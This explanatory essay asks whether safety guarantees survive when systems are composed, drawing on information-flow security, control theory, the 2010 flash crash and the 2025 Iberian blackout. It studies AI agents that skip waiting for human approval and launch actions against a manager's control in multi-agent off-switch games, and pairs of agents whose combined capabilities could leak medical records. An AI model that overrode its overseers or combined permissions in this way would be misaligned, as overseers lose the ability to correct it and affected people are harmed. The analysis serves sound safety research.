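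A proof about one part of a system can fail to carry over to the whole, even if it covers every possible input, when it concerns what the part could have done as well as what it does. Computer security researchers discovered this when they tried to build secure systems out of secure machines.

### How two secure machines leak a secret

A computer shared by officers with a security clearance and clerks without one satisfies noninterference if the officers' secret inputs do not affect what the clerks see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this definition in 1982 for machines whose inputs fully determine their outputs. The outputs of many machines also depend on timing or chance. For these, Daryl McCullough used a generalised version, which requires that a clerk can never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they see.

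McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) show that two machines with this property can form a system without it. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) describes the counterexample in detail. Its two machines can be called Front and Back.

Front answers every secret message with a secret reply. When a clerk types "cancel", Front eventually issues its own "cancel". If Front has answered all its secret messages by then, it may also display "nothing to cancel", or it may display nothing. Back works the same way, except that it issues no "cancel" and checks for unanswered messages at the moment a "cancel" arrives.

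Each machine is secure by itself. A clerk who sees "nothing to cancel" learns that no secret message is waiting, but not whether there were any earlier, since they could all have been answered. If the notice doesn't appear, the clerk learns nothing, because displaying it is optional.

When the two machines are connected, Front's secret replies go to Back as new secret messages, and Back's replies go to Front. Front's "cancel" also goes to Back, without delay. If an officer types one secret message, Front answers it, Back answers that reply, and so on. At every moment one of the two machines has an unanswered message, so they cannot both display "nothing to cancel". A clerk who sees "nothing to cancel" on both displays therefore knows that no officer has typed anything.

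McLean also calculated how much this reveals, assuming that a machine with no message waiting displays "nothing to cancel" half the time and that a circulating message is equally likely to be in either machine.

| What the clerk sees | No secret message | A secret message is circulating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either display | 25% | 50% |
| "Nothing to cancel" on Front only | 25% | 25% |
| "Nothing to cancel" on Back only | 25% | 25% |
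| "Nothing to cancel" on both | 25% | 0% |

A spy program among the officers' software could use the difference to send a clerk roughly a sixth of a bit with each "cancel". Neither machine leaks anything by itself if it answers messages faster than the spy program can produce them, because it never has a message waiting when a "cancel" comes. The connected pair still leaks, however fast the machines are, because the message never stops circulating.

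Secrecy fails here, although the payment limit survives any connection, because secrecy depends on alternatives. A program that shows the clerk a random digit, whatever the officers type, reveals nothing about what they typed. A program that shows the clerk the officer's own digit reveals everything, even though the random program could have displayed the same digit. The second program lacks the other possible outputs that kept the digit secret. Connecting machines in a loop also removes possible outputs, because each machine's output has to fit what the other received. A limit on payments survives this because removing possible behaviours does not create new ways to break the limit.

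McLean distinguished three ways of connecting two machines: side by side without contact, in a chain where one feeds the other, and in a loop. Generalised noninterference survives the first two, so the failure in McCullough's example comes from the loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when machines are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting them that preserves it with feedback. If each machine satisfies noninterference, a builder can therefore establish the whole system's secrecy by checking that the wiring diagram has no loops, without knowing what the messages mean.

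*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) presents McCullough's remedy, a stricter property called restrictiveness. Any collection of restrictive machines forms a restrictive system, even with loops. Roughly, a secret input must leave a machine in a state that reacts to the very next public input as if the secret input had never come. Back breaks this rule. If "cancel" arrives after a secret message but before the reply, Back can't display "nothing to cancel", though it could have done so without the message. Ordinary noninterference allows this because Back might have replied before "cancel" arrived. Restrictiveness rules it out because a neighbour may send "cancel" before Back replies.

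Weaker conditions remain popular because they are easier to satisfy. Several practical security tools, including Jif and JSFlow, enforce one that lets a secret affect whether a program's public output continues, but not what it contains. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that this condition can fail when two programs that each satisfy it run side by side, even if they never exchange messages. For example, a program might print dots forever if a secret bit is 0 and print nothing if it is 1. The condition permits this, on the assumption that an observer can't tell a silent program from a slow one. But if a second program keeps printing ticks, and the computer gives both programs turns to run, an observer who sees only ticks can work out that the bit is 1. They also showed that a stricter condition, which forbids secrets from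 affecting whether output continues, still holds when programs are combined.

### The small-gain theorem

Guarantees can still hold when parts form a loop. The small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames published in 1966, gives a condition under which two stable parts remain stable when each feeds the other.

The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can magnify its input. If a part has gain g, its output is never larger than g times its input, whatever the input is. "Larger" can refer, for example, to the highest value reached so far. Let the parts have gains g₁ and g₂, and let each receive the other's output plus a disturbance from outside, of size d₁ or d₂. The total inputs x₁ and x₂ then satisfy

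x₁ ≤ d₁ + g₂x₂ and x₂ ≤ d₂ + g₁x₁.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives x₁(1 − g₁g₂) ≤ d₁ + g₂d₂. If g₁g₂ is less than 1, one can divide by the bracket:

x₁ ≤ (d₁ + g₂d₂) / (1 − g₁g₂).

A limited disturbance then has only a limited effect. The product g₁g₂ is an upper bound on the loop gain that drove up the price of the book about flies.

Suppose a shop's program orders at most 1.6 extra units for each unit of shortage it forecasts, and the factory's program raises its own shortage forecast by at most 0.5 units for each extra unit ordered. Each round of reactions is then at most 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, times the size of the one before. If a strike causes a shortage of 10 units, the reactions add at most 8 units to the forecast, then 6.4, then 5.1, and the effect dies away. Even if strikes add 10 units in every round, the forecast shortage never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50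 units.

If the factory's program instead raises its forecast by up to 0.75 units, the product is 1.2 and the theorem no longer gives a limit. If both programs react as strongly as they can, a single shortage of 10 units grows to 12, then 14.4, and reaches 62 after ten rounds.

A loop gain above 1 does not prove that a system is unstable. The agents that chose between two servers had a loop gain of 3.4, and they settled down as long as their information was fresh, because each reaction opposed the deviation that caused it. The small-gain theorem ignores the direction and timing of reactions, so it cannot certify many useful controllers, but its guarantees hold for any timing. This is why no delay could make those agents oscillate once their loop gain was below 1.

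The theorem requires only one number for each part, its gain, and no knowledge of how the part works. But the gain must hold for every input, and for language-model agents it is often unclear what to measure, because a message has no natural size. One option is to count messages. If two automatic email responders each answer every message, each has a gain of 1, and a single email can keep them replying to each other forever. If a mail server lets each of them answer only every second message, the exchange soon stops, whatever the emails contain.

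### Checking each part under assumptions about the others

Software engineers have a more general method, assume-guarantee reasoning, which goes back to work by Cliff Jones in the early 1980s. They check each part under stated assumptions about its neighbours, and then check that the neighbours' guarantees meet those assumptions.

The method would have exposed the fault in the two booksellers' pricing before anyone ran the programs. Suppose profnath wants to guarantee that its price never exceeds a ceiling P, assuming that bordeebook's never exceeds a ceiling B. Since profnath charges 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, P must be at least 0.9983B. Bordeebook charges 1.270589 times profnath's price, so B must be at least 1.270589P. Together these conditions require P to be at least 1.268P, which is impossible for any positive price. If bordeebook's program has a fixed maximum of $200, however,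 it can guarantee B = 200 without any assumption, so profnath never charges more than $199.66. Profnath's owner can work out this limit from bordeebook's maximum without knowing how bordeebook calculates its prices.

Combining guarantees that depend on each other can lead to circular reasoning. Two agents that spend from the same account might each have this guarantee: "If the other agent has never spent more than $100 in an hour so far, I will not do so in my next step." Neither has spent anything at the start, so neither exceeds the limit in the first step, which means neither does in the second, and so on. Together, the guarantees prove that the pair never spends more than $200 in an hour. The argument is not circular because each agent relies only on what the other has already done.

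Guarantees for each part do not carry over to the whole when they are promises about the future such as "I will deliver my report eventually, provided that the other agent eventually delivers its own." Both agents can keep this promise while waiting forever for each other. To prove that the reports will arrive, an engineer needs one agent that delivers without waiting for the other.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a general principle for when such reasoning is valid. It lets an engineer determine from the parts' specifications whether the whole meets its own. But McLean showed that the principle applies only to properties that one can check in each run separately, so it does not cover noninterference.

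The method also depends on the assumptions being true. Once a part receives an input that its specification excludes, it can do anything without violating the specification. The list of assumptions may leave out a channel through which parts affect each other, such as the stock of free tables in the restaurant example.

### Agents that accept an off switch alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it is willing to wait for human approval and to accept correction or shutdown. Some researchers have asked whether a system made up of corrigible agents is also corrigible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) takes a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for a single agent and extends it to multiple agents.

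In that model, an agent can carry out an action at once, wait for a human to approve or forbid it, or switch itself off. The agent wants what the human wants but is not sure what that is. Suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 1 on average, because the human approves the action if it is worth +2 and forbids it if it is worth −1. The agent therefore prefers to wait.

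Humans also make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough may prefer to act. Agrawal and colleagues proved exactly when this happens if the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where β measures how erratic the human is. At β = 1, for example, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. If σ is also 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above this range it acts without permission, and below it, it switches itself off.

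An earlier version of the paper uses a cyber crisis to illustrate the two-agent case. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act, wait for its government, or switch off. Agrawal and colleagues chose the following payoffs, with system 1's payoff first in each pair.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
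| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Agrawal and colleagues define individual corrigibility as waiting in this case, and by symmetry system 2 has it too. If system 2 waits, system 1 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it still waits. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts. It is therefore an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act.

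Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has at least one equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait. By this definition the two systems are incorrigible because the bad equilibrium exists, even though the good one gives each of them twice as much. The table does not imply that they will end up in the bad one. If system 1 thinks that system 2 will act with probability p, acting is worth 4 − p to system 1 and waiting is worth 6 − 4p, so it should act only if p is greater than two-thirds. Mutual suspicion can therefore defeat corrigibility here, but only if it is strong.

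The published version avoids this objection with a different example. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without permission. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint profit is 0.4 times what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 0.6 times what campaign 2 would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with σ = β = 1. Since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait for permission if the other agent were off.

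When both agents are switched on and agent 2 launches, agent 1's expected payoff is −0.10 if it launches and −0.18 if it waits. If agent 2 waits, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.41 if it launches and 0.39 if it waits. Agent 1 therefore launches in either case. Agent 2 can predict this, and it launches too because it then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. This is the only equilibrium, although each agent would expect about 0.4 if both waited. Each agent launches to prevent the manager from running only the other campaign.

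Agrawal and colleagues also found that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in a group of any size, whatever they believe, if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values. The other agents then contribute the same value whether an agent acts, waits or switches off, so their contribution doesn't affect which option that agent prefers.

When values do not simply add up, an agent's decision depends on its marginal contribution, which is the joint value minus the value of the other's action alone. An agent waits while the other acts if its beliefs about this difference pass the single-agent test. For agent 1 in the advertising example, the difference has a mean of 0.384, which is above the limit of 0.16, so the agent launches. If the agents agreed that both campaigns would earn 0.48, the mean would be zero, and neither would override the manager just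 because the other had done so. If the agents were more uncertain, with a standard deviation above about 1.55 instead of 1, each would also wait even if the other launched.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break the guarantee. In one of their examples, acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, so an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55 when the other agent acts, and no longer waits. But an agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait with any bonus up to 0.3. The guarantee is therefore fairly robust except for agents that were already close to acting without permission. Agrawal and colleagues also report failures with many other ways of combining values. These results all come from calculations about idealised agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate.

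### Harmless abilities that combine

Two agents can also be dangerous together without any strategic reasoning. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a counterexample with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can also do f. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe alone, but together they can do f. For instance, if one agent can read customers' medical records and another can send email to anyone, together they can publish the records.

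Spera describes this as the first formal proof that safety does not compose in such systems, but concedes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and computer scientists have long known it in other forms, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera's main additions are the application to AI agents and a method of checking them, on which he has a provisional patent.

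The counterexample depends on a rule with two conditions, where a capability requires two others together. If every capability followed from a single other capability, two safe agents would always be safe together. Rules with several conditions are common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which AI agents use software tools. Most of these combinations are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel to complete an itinerary, so the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

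Checking a team means pooling its members' capabilities and applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. The team is safe if f is not among the results. This is fast even for large systems, although listing every dangerous combination in advance can take impractically long. The check assumes that the agents share all their capabilities, so a team that passes is safe however its members interact, provided that the list of capabilities and rules is complete. The check ignores who communicates with whom, so a team that fails may still be harmless if no channel connects the agent that reads the records to the one that sends the email.

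Spera concludes that better component design cannot repair the failure. This is true if "safe" means only that an agent cannot do anything forbidden when acting alone. But a designer could build the email agent so that it never sends medical records, whoever supplies them, and that guarantee would also hold in a team.

### What a guarantee must cover

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it waits while all others are off, and Spera calls an agent safe if it can do no harm with its own capabilities. Neither definition covers what happens when another agent acts or supplies something. Guarantees for the parts can be combined only if each one specifies what its part will do for every input its neighbours might supply, or states which inputs it assumes so that someone can check that the neighbours supply only those. If the parts form a loop, someone must also show that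 their effects die out or that each part relies only on what the others have already done.

In Reid and colleagues' example, an IT agent gives new employees access to a company's computers. Evidence that it granted the right access in 1,000 tests does not carry over to the whole system, because a personnel agent may send it a request unlike any in the tests. A guarantee that it grants the right access if the personnel agent reports the employee's role correctly carries over if someone can guarantee those reports. A guarantee that it never grants access to the payroll system, whatever any agent tells it, does not depend on those reports, but it carries over only if the IT agent has no other way to change permissions, such as editing a shared file.

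Nobody can currently prove that a language model will respond acceptably to every possible message, so a guarantee of this last kind has to come from ordinary software around the model, such as a program that rejects any request for payroll access. The software's designer has to know every channel through which an agent could change permissions, but does not have to predict what the agents will write to one another. This narrows step 4 of the argument about control. For a guarantee to carry over to the whole system, designers need to know where interactions can occur and limit their effects, which requires much less than understanding how the interactions unfold.

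## What do failures of earlier automated systems show about interactions?

The pricing loop between two booksellers had only two parts, and both did what their owners intended. Large automated systems have thousands of parts, some of which are usually faulty, so it takes a detailed investigation to separate the effects of the faults from those of the interactions. Investigators have published detailed reconstructions of the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

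### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the findings of their joint investigation on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the documents.

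The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalled that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers had difficulty finding buyers. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule seems prudent because the program should sell quickly only when many others are buying.

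The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. These programs soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the asset manager's program sold faster, even though no more people wanted to keep the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In one 14-second period after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

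A simple model shows how resales undermine the 9% rule. Suppose that all other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + ks) in the next, so the loop gain is 0.09k. Its sales settle at 989 contracts a minute with k = 1, at 1,957 with k = 6, and at 9,000 with k = 10. With k = 12 or more, they grow until the order is complete. The regulators' staff likewise concluded that high volume does not reliably indicate that a market has enough buyers, according to the passage reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

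At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), a training institute for the financial industry, explains that this "stop logic" is meant to prevent chains of stop-loss orders. These orders sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose.

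The asset manager's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its sales alone can't explain the fall. Their effect depended on what the other traders were doing. The program's rule also mattered. Within the previous year, the same asset manager had made a sale at least as large, using human traders and several programs that took price and time into account. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell and no crash followed, although the market may also have been calmer.

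The five-second pause applied only to futures, where it stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. Many firms that traded individual shares used programs that paused separately when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they left the market with very few buyers and sellers, which made trading harder for the firms that remained. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The regulators' staff counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

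#### Who caused it?

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on the large sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also argued that economic conditions were deteriorating and that its safeguards had worked as designed. But the 9% figure largely follows from the program's rule, and share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The staff's net figures are more informative. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of the just over 80,000 contracts sold by all sellers who were not short-term intermediaries, or roughly two-fifths of the lasting selling pressure.

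In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of every E-Mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Anyone watching the traders' programs earlier that week would have seen the same behaviour without the harmful result.

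The regulators' findings also left out a possible cause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said the orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much they affected the market that day.

AI safety writers often cite the crash as a precedent. In an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva present it as an interaction problem "between AI systems". They write that escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute crash that cost about $1 trillion. These interactions did contribute, but $1 trillion is roughly how much the market value of shares briefly fell, and most of that value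 soon returned. People who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. The essay also leaves out the asset manager's program, which was not a high-frequency trader and followed a fixed rule that few people would now call AI.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A power grid cannot be paused the way an exchange can stop trading for five seconds. On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, with leaders from two unaffected countries. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind because the voltage was too high rather than too low.

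Alternating current carries reactive power as well as the power that consumers use. Reactive power does no useful work, but a surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and many generators can absorb it. So can devices called shunt reactors, which grid operators switch on when the voltage is high.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France reduced Spain's exports and reconnected power lines. This ended the oscillations but raised the voltage, which was still within the normal range at 12:32. Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, so they absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz with a capacity of 727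 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 megawatts in five provinces a second or two later. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada disconnection, Spain and Portugal had lost their last link to France and the whole system had collapsed.

In the panel's analysis, each generator that disconnected had been absorbing some reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the rest and led to further disconnections. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the panel's findings, describes a second way that disconnections raised the voltage. Small solar systems also disconnected, so local networks drew more power from the transmission grid, which left some of its lines more lightly loaded. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, overvoltage protection caused some of the losses just after 12:33:16, but the panel could not establish the cause of most of them.

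#### Who broke the rules?

Some of the parts that contributed to the blackout followed their rules and others did not.

| Part | What it did | Did it follow its rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants with a fixed power factor | Absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell | Yes |
| Conventional power stations | Several provided less voltage support than the operator's reference values required | Some did not, unless they had exemptions |
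| Overvoltage protection at generating plants | Disconnected some plants too early | No, in at least ten disconnections |
| Small rooftop solar systems | Disconnected without the grid operators being able to see it | No rule required them to withstand high voltage |
| Automatic load shedding | Disconnected consumers but could not stop the collapse | Yes |

A plant with a fixed power factor keeps its reactive power in proportion to its output. If it absorbs 20 units for every 100 units of power it produces, its absorption drops from 100 to 80 when its output falls from 500 to 400, even if the voltage is already too high. Spanish regulations required plants to operate this way. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years also required plants to be able to control voltage, but nobody had used this capability.

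The clearest violations concerned protection settings. Some plants had thresholds below the legal limits, and others disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that some measured the voltage away from the point where they joined the grid. *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, a news summary by Particle.news, reports that the first large loss, near Granada, also occurred below the legal threshold.

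But the rules left little room for error even when everyone followed them. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts "occasionally", a term that nobody had defined, as the Spanish regulator CNMC concedes in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026). Some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Many plants also share a private line to the grid, an arrangement that the European rules had not foreseen. Checking reactive power where such a line meets the grid is complicated, so inspectors could instead check each plant at its own terminals, which may be far from that point. A plant could therefore pass its test even when the plants together did not provide what the grid needed.

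The usual safety tests did not reveal the danger. Digital Substation reports that the grid operators' calculations that morning showed the system could survive the loss of any single component, which is the standard test. The high voltage also did not count as an incident on the official scale. According to the section of the panel's report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, and the scale includes only periods longer than 30 seconds.

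The companies still blame one another. The power companies' association blames the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for running too few conventional power stations that day and ignoring earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). A separate EPRI note lends some support to the first complaint, reporting that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day of 2025 on record, after one became unavailable the night before and was not replaced. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, and in its own account, Red Eléctrica (2025) calls for a review of the generators' protection settings.

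The regulator opened proceedings against both sides in April 2026. CNMC (2026) stressed that the blackout had many causes, so the suspected breaches do not by themselves make a company the cause. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator was about to propose the first fines, for minor breaches. The law caps these fines at €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Three cases are classed as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company.

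### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex if they occur in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is tight if one event follows another rapidly, with little slack and no time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal, however rare they are, because they result from the nature of the system. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

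Safeguards helped spread both failures. The trading firms' pauses drove away buyers and sellers, and the generators' protection removed voltage control. A later fix in Spain also had side effects. In June 2025 Red Eléctrica told generators to hold the voltage between 400 and 405 kilovolts. It later widened the range to 390–410 kilovolts because, according to the CNMC, the narrower range required abrupt changes that would wear out the machines.

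The theory is weaker as a prediction. Perrow's 1984 chart classed power grids as tightly coupled but with fairly simple interactions, so it would not have identified the Spanish grid as a likely site of a normal accident. His claim that such accidents are inevitable is also hard to test, because a system that has run safely for decades may not have failed yet. The five-second pause also shows that tight coupling is sometimes a design choice. The pause gave traders a little slack, and E-Mini prices stopped falling even though the same complicated mix of programs was still trading.

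Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats safety as a problem of control. Designers should work out which states of the whole system are dangerous, and then make sure that someone or something keeps the system out of them. An accident means that this control was missing or inadequate, even if no component broke. She lists four ways in which control can fail, and the blackout contains an example of each:

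- Nobody takes a necessary action. The wind and solar plants did not respond to the rising voltage.
- Someone takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The measures against the oscillations raised the voltage.
- An action comes too early or too late. Some generators disconnected too early, and operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, so only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.
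- An action continues for too long. One link went on exporting a constant amount of power to France while Spain's own supply was collapsing.

Leveson also emphasises that a controller needs an adequate model of what it controls. The automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal was designed on the assumption that the danger would be a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting consumers helps in that case, but it does not remove a surplus of reactive power.

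People in Spain had identified much of the problem before the blackout, not only in hindsight. According to the CNMC's report, Red Eléctrica proposed a revision of the voltage-control rules in July 2021. The regulator raised technical and legal questions, ran two pilot projects, and adopted new rules in June 2025, two months after the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade. To provide that reserve, engineers needed to know what raises and lowers the voltage, but not which plants would disconnect or in what order.

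The market crash supports Leveson's view less strongly. The asset manager could easily have limited the price at which its program sold. But no single authority designed the interactions among the trading firms, and each firm had good reasons to pause its own trading. Regulators could prevent another such crash only by imposing limits on the whole market, and they soon introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

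In the 1980s a third group of researchers, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied complex systems that rarely fail: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric. Several of these should have had frequent serious accidents by Perrow's criteria. The researchers attributed their safety to constant training, overlapping checks, the reporting of small errors, and a habit of letting whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that even the organisations in charge of American nuclear weapons, which seemed highly reliable, had come close to disaster more often than outsiders knew.

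The European grid had not had a blackout this severe for more than 20 years, which gives some support to the Berkeley view. Operators also dealt skilfully with the oscillations that morning, but 27 seconds was not enough time for people to diagnose the cascade and switch on the remaining reactors. There was also no single organisation whose members could share information and correct one another. Even after the blackout, the panel had great difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

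The Berkeley researchers' emphasis on small errors applies more directly. EPRI recorded that overvoltage protection had disconnected power plants in Spain before 2025, and the panel found similar causes behind a 2024 blackout in south-eastern Europe. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Such checks could have revealed faulty protection settings one at a time, before many plants faced high voltage at once.

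## Must one understand the interactions in order to control the system?

Engineers could have prevented the Iberian blackout without predicting how it would unfold. This casts doubt on step 4 of the argument, that controlling a system requires knowing the interactions within it. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, tried to work out mathematically what every controller must have. People still cite one of their theorems as proof that a controller needs a model of what it controls.

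### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, published a more modest result, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It relates the number of different disturbances a system faces to the number of different responses its controller has.

Suppose an unheated room would be at 8, 12, 16 or 20 degrees, depending on the weather, and a heater has settings that warm it by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. The table gives the resulting temperatures.

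| Unheated room | Off | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | **20** | 24 |
| 16 | 16 | **20** | 24 | 28 |
| 20 | **20** | 24 | 28 | 32 |

With all four settings, a caretaker can always reach 20 degrees. If only "off" and "+8" work, she can manage 16 degrees on some days and 20 on others. No two settings would let her hold a single temperature, because she would have to use one of them for at least two kinds of weather, and the four temperatures in each column are all different. In general, d disturbances and r responses leave at least d/r different outcomes.

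Ashby's law of requisite variety applies only if the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. In a house with very thick walls, one heating setting might suit several kinds of weather. Similarly, the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 helped without anyone having to match it to the cause of the fall in prices.

Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair can either be in conflict or not, the group has 2¹²²⁵ possible states. No operator has that many responses, but she has to counteract only the differences that change an outcome she cares about. She can also limit what the agents do to one another so that fewer disturbances arise. The law sets a minimum number of responses and does not require her to understand anything. However, a caretaker with all four settings still has to know, or find out by trying, which one suits the weather.

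### Must a good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that designing a controller requires building a model of the system. Designers had regarded modelling as only one of many ways to begin.

They call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. Suppose the four kinds of weather are equally common and the caretaker always brings the room to 20 degrees, except that in 12-degree weather she tosses a coin to choose between "+8" and "+4". The room is then at 20 degrees seven times out of eight and at 16 degrees otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. If she always chooses "+8" in that weather, the entropy falls to zero.

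The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same situation, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in the same situation. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can keep to one of them without raising the entropy. So the simplest optimal regulator has one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

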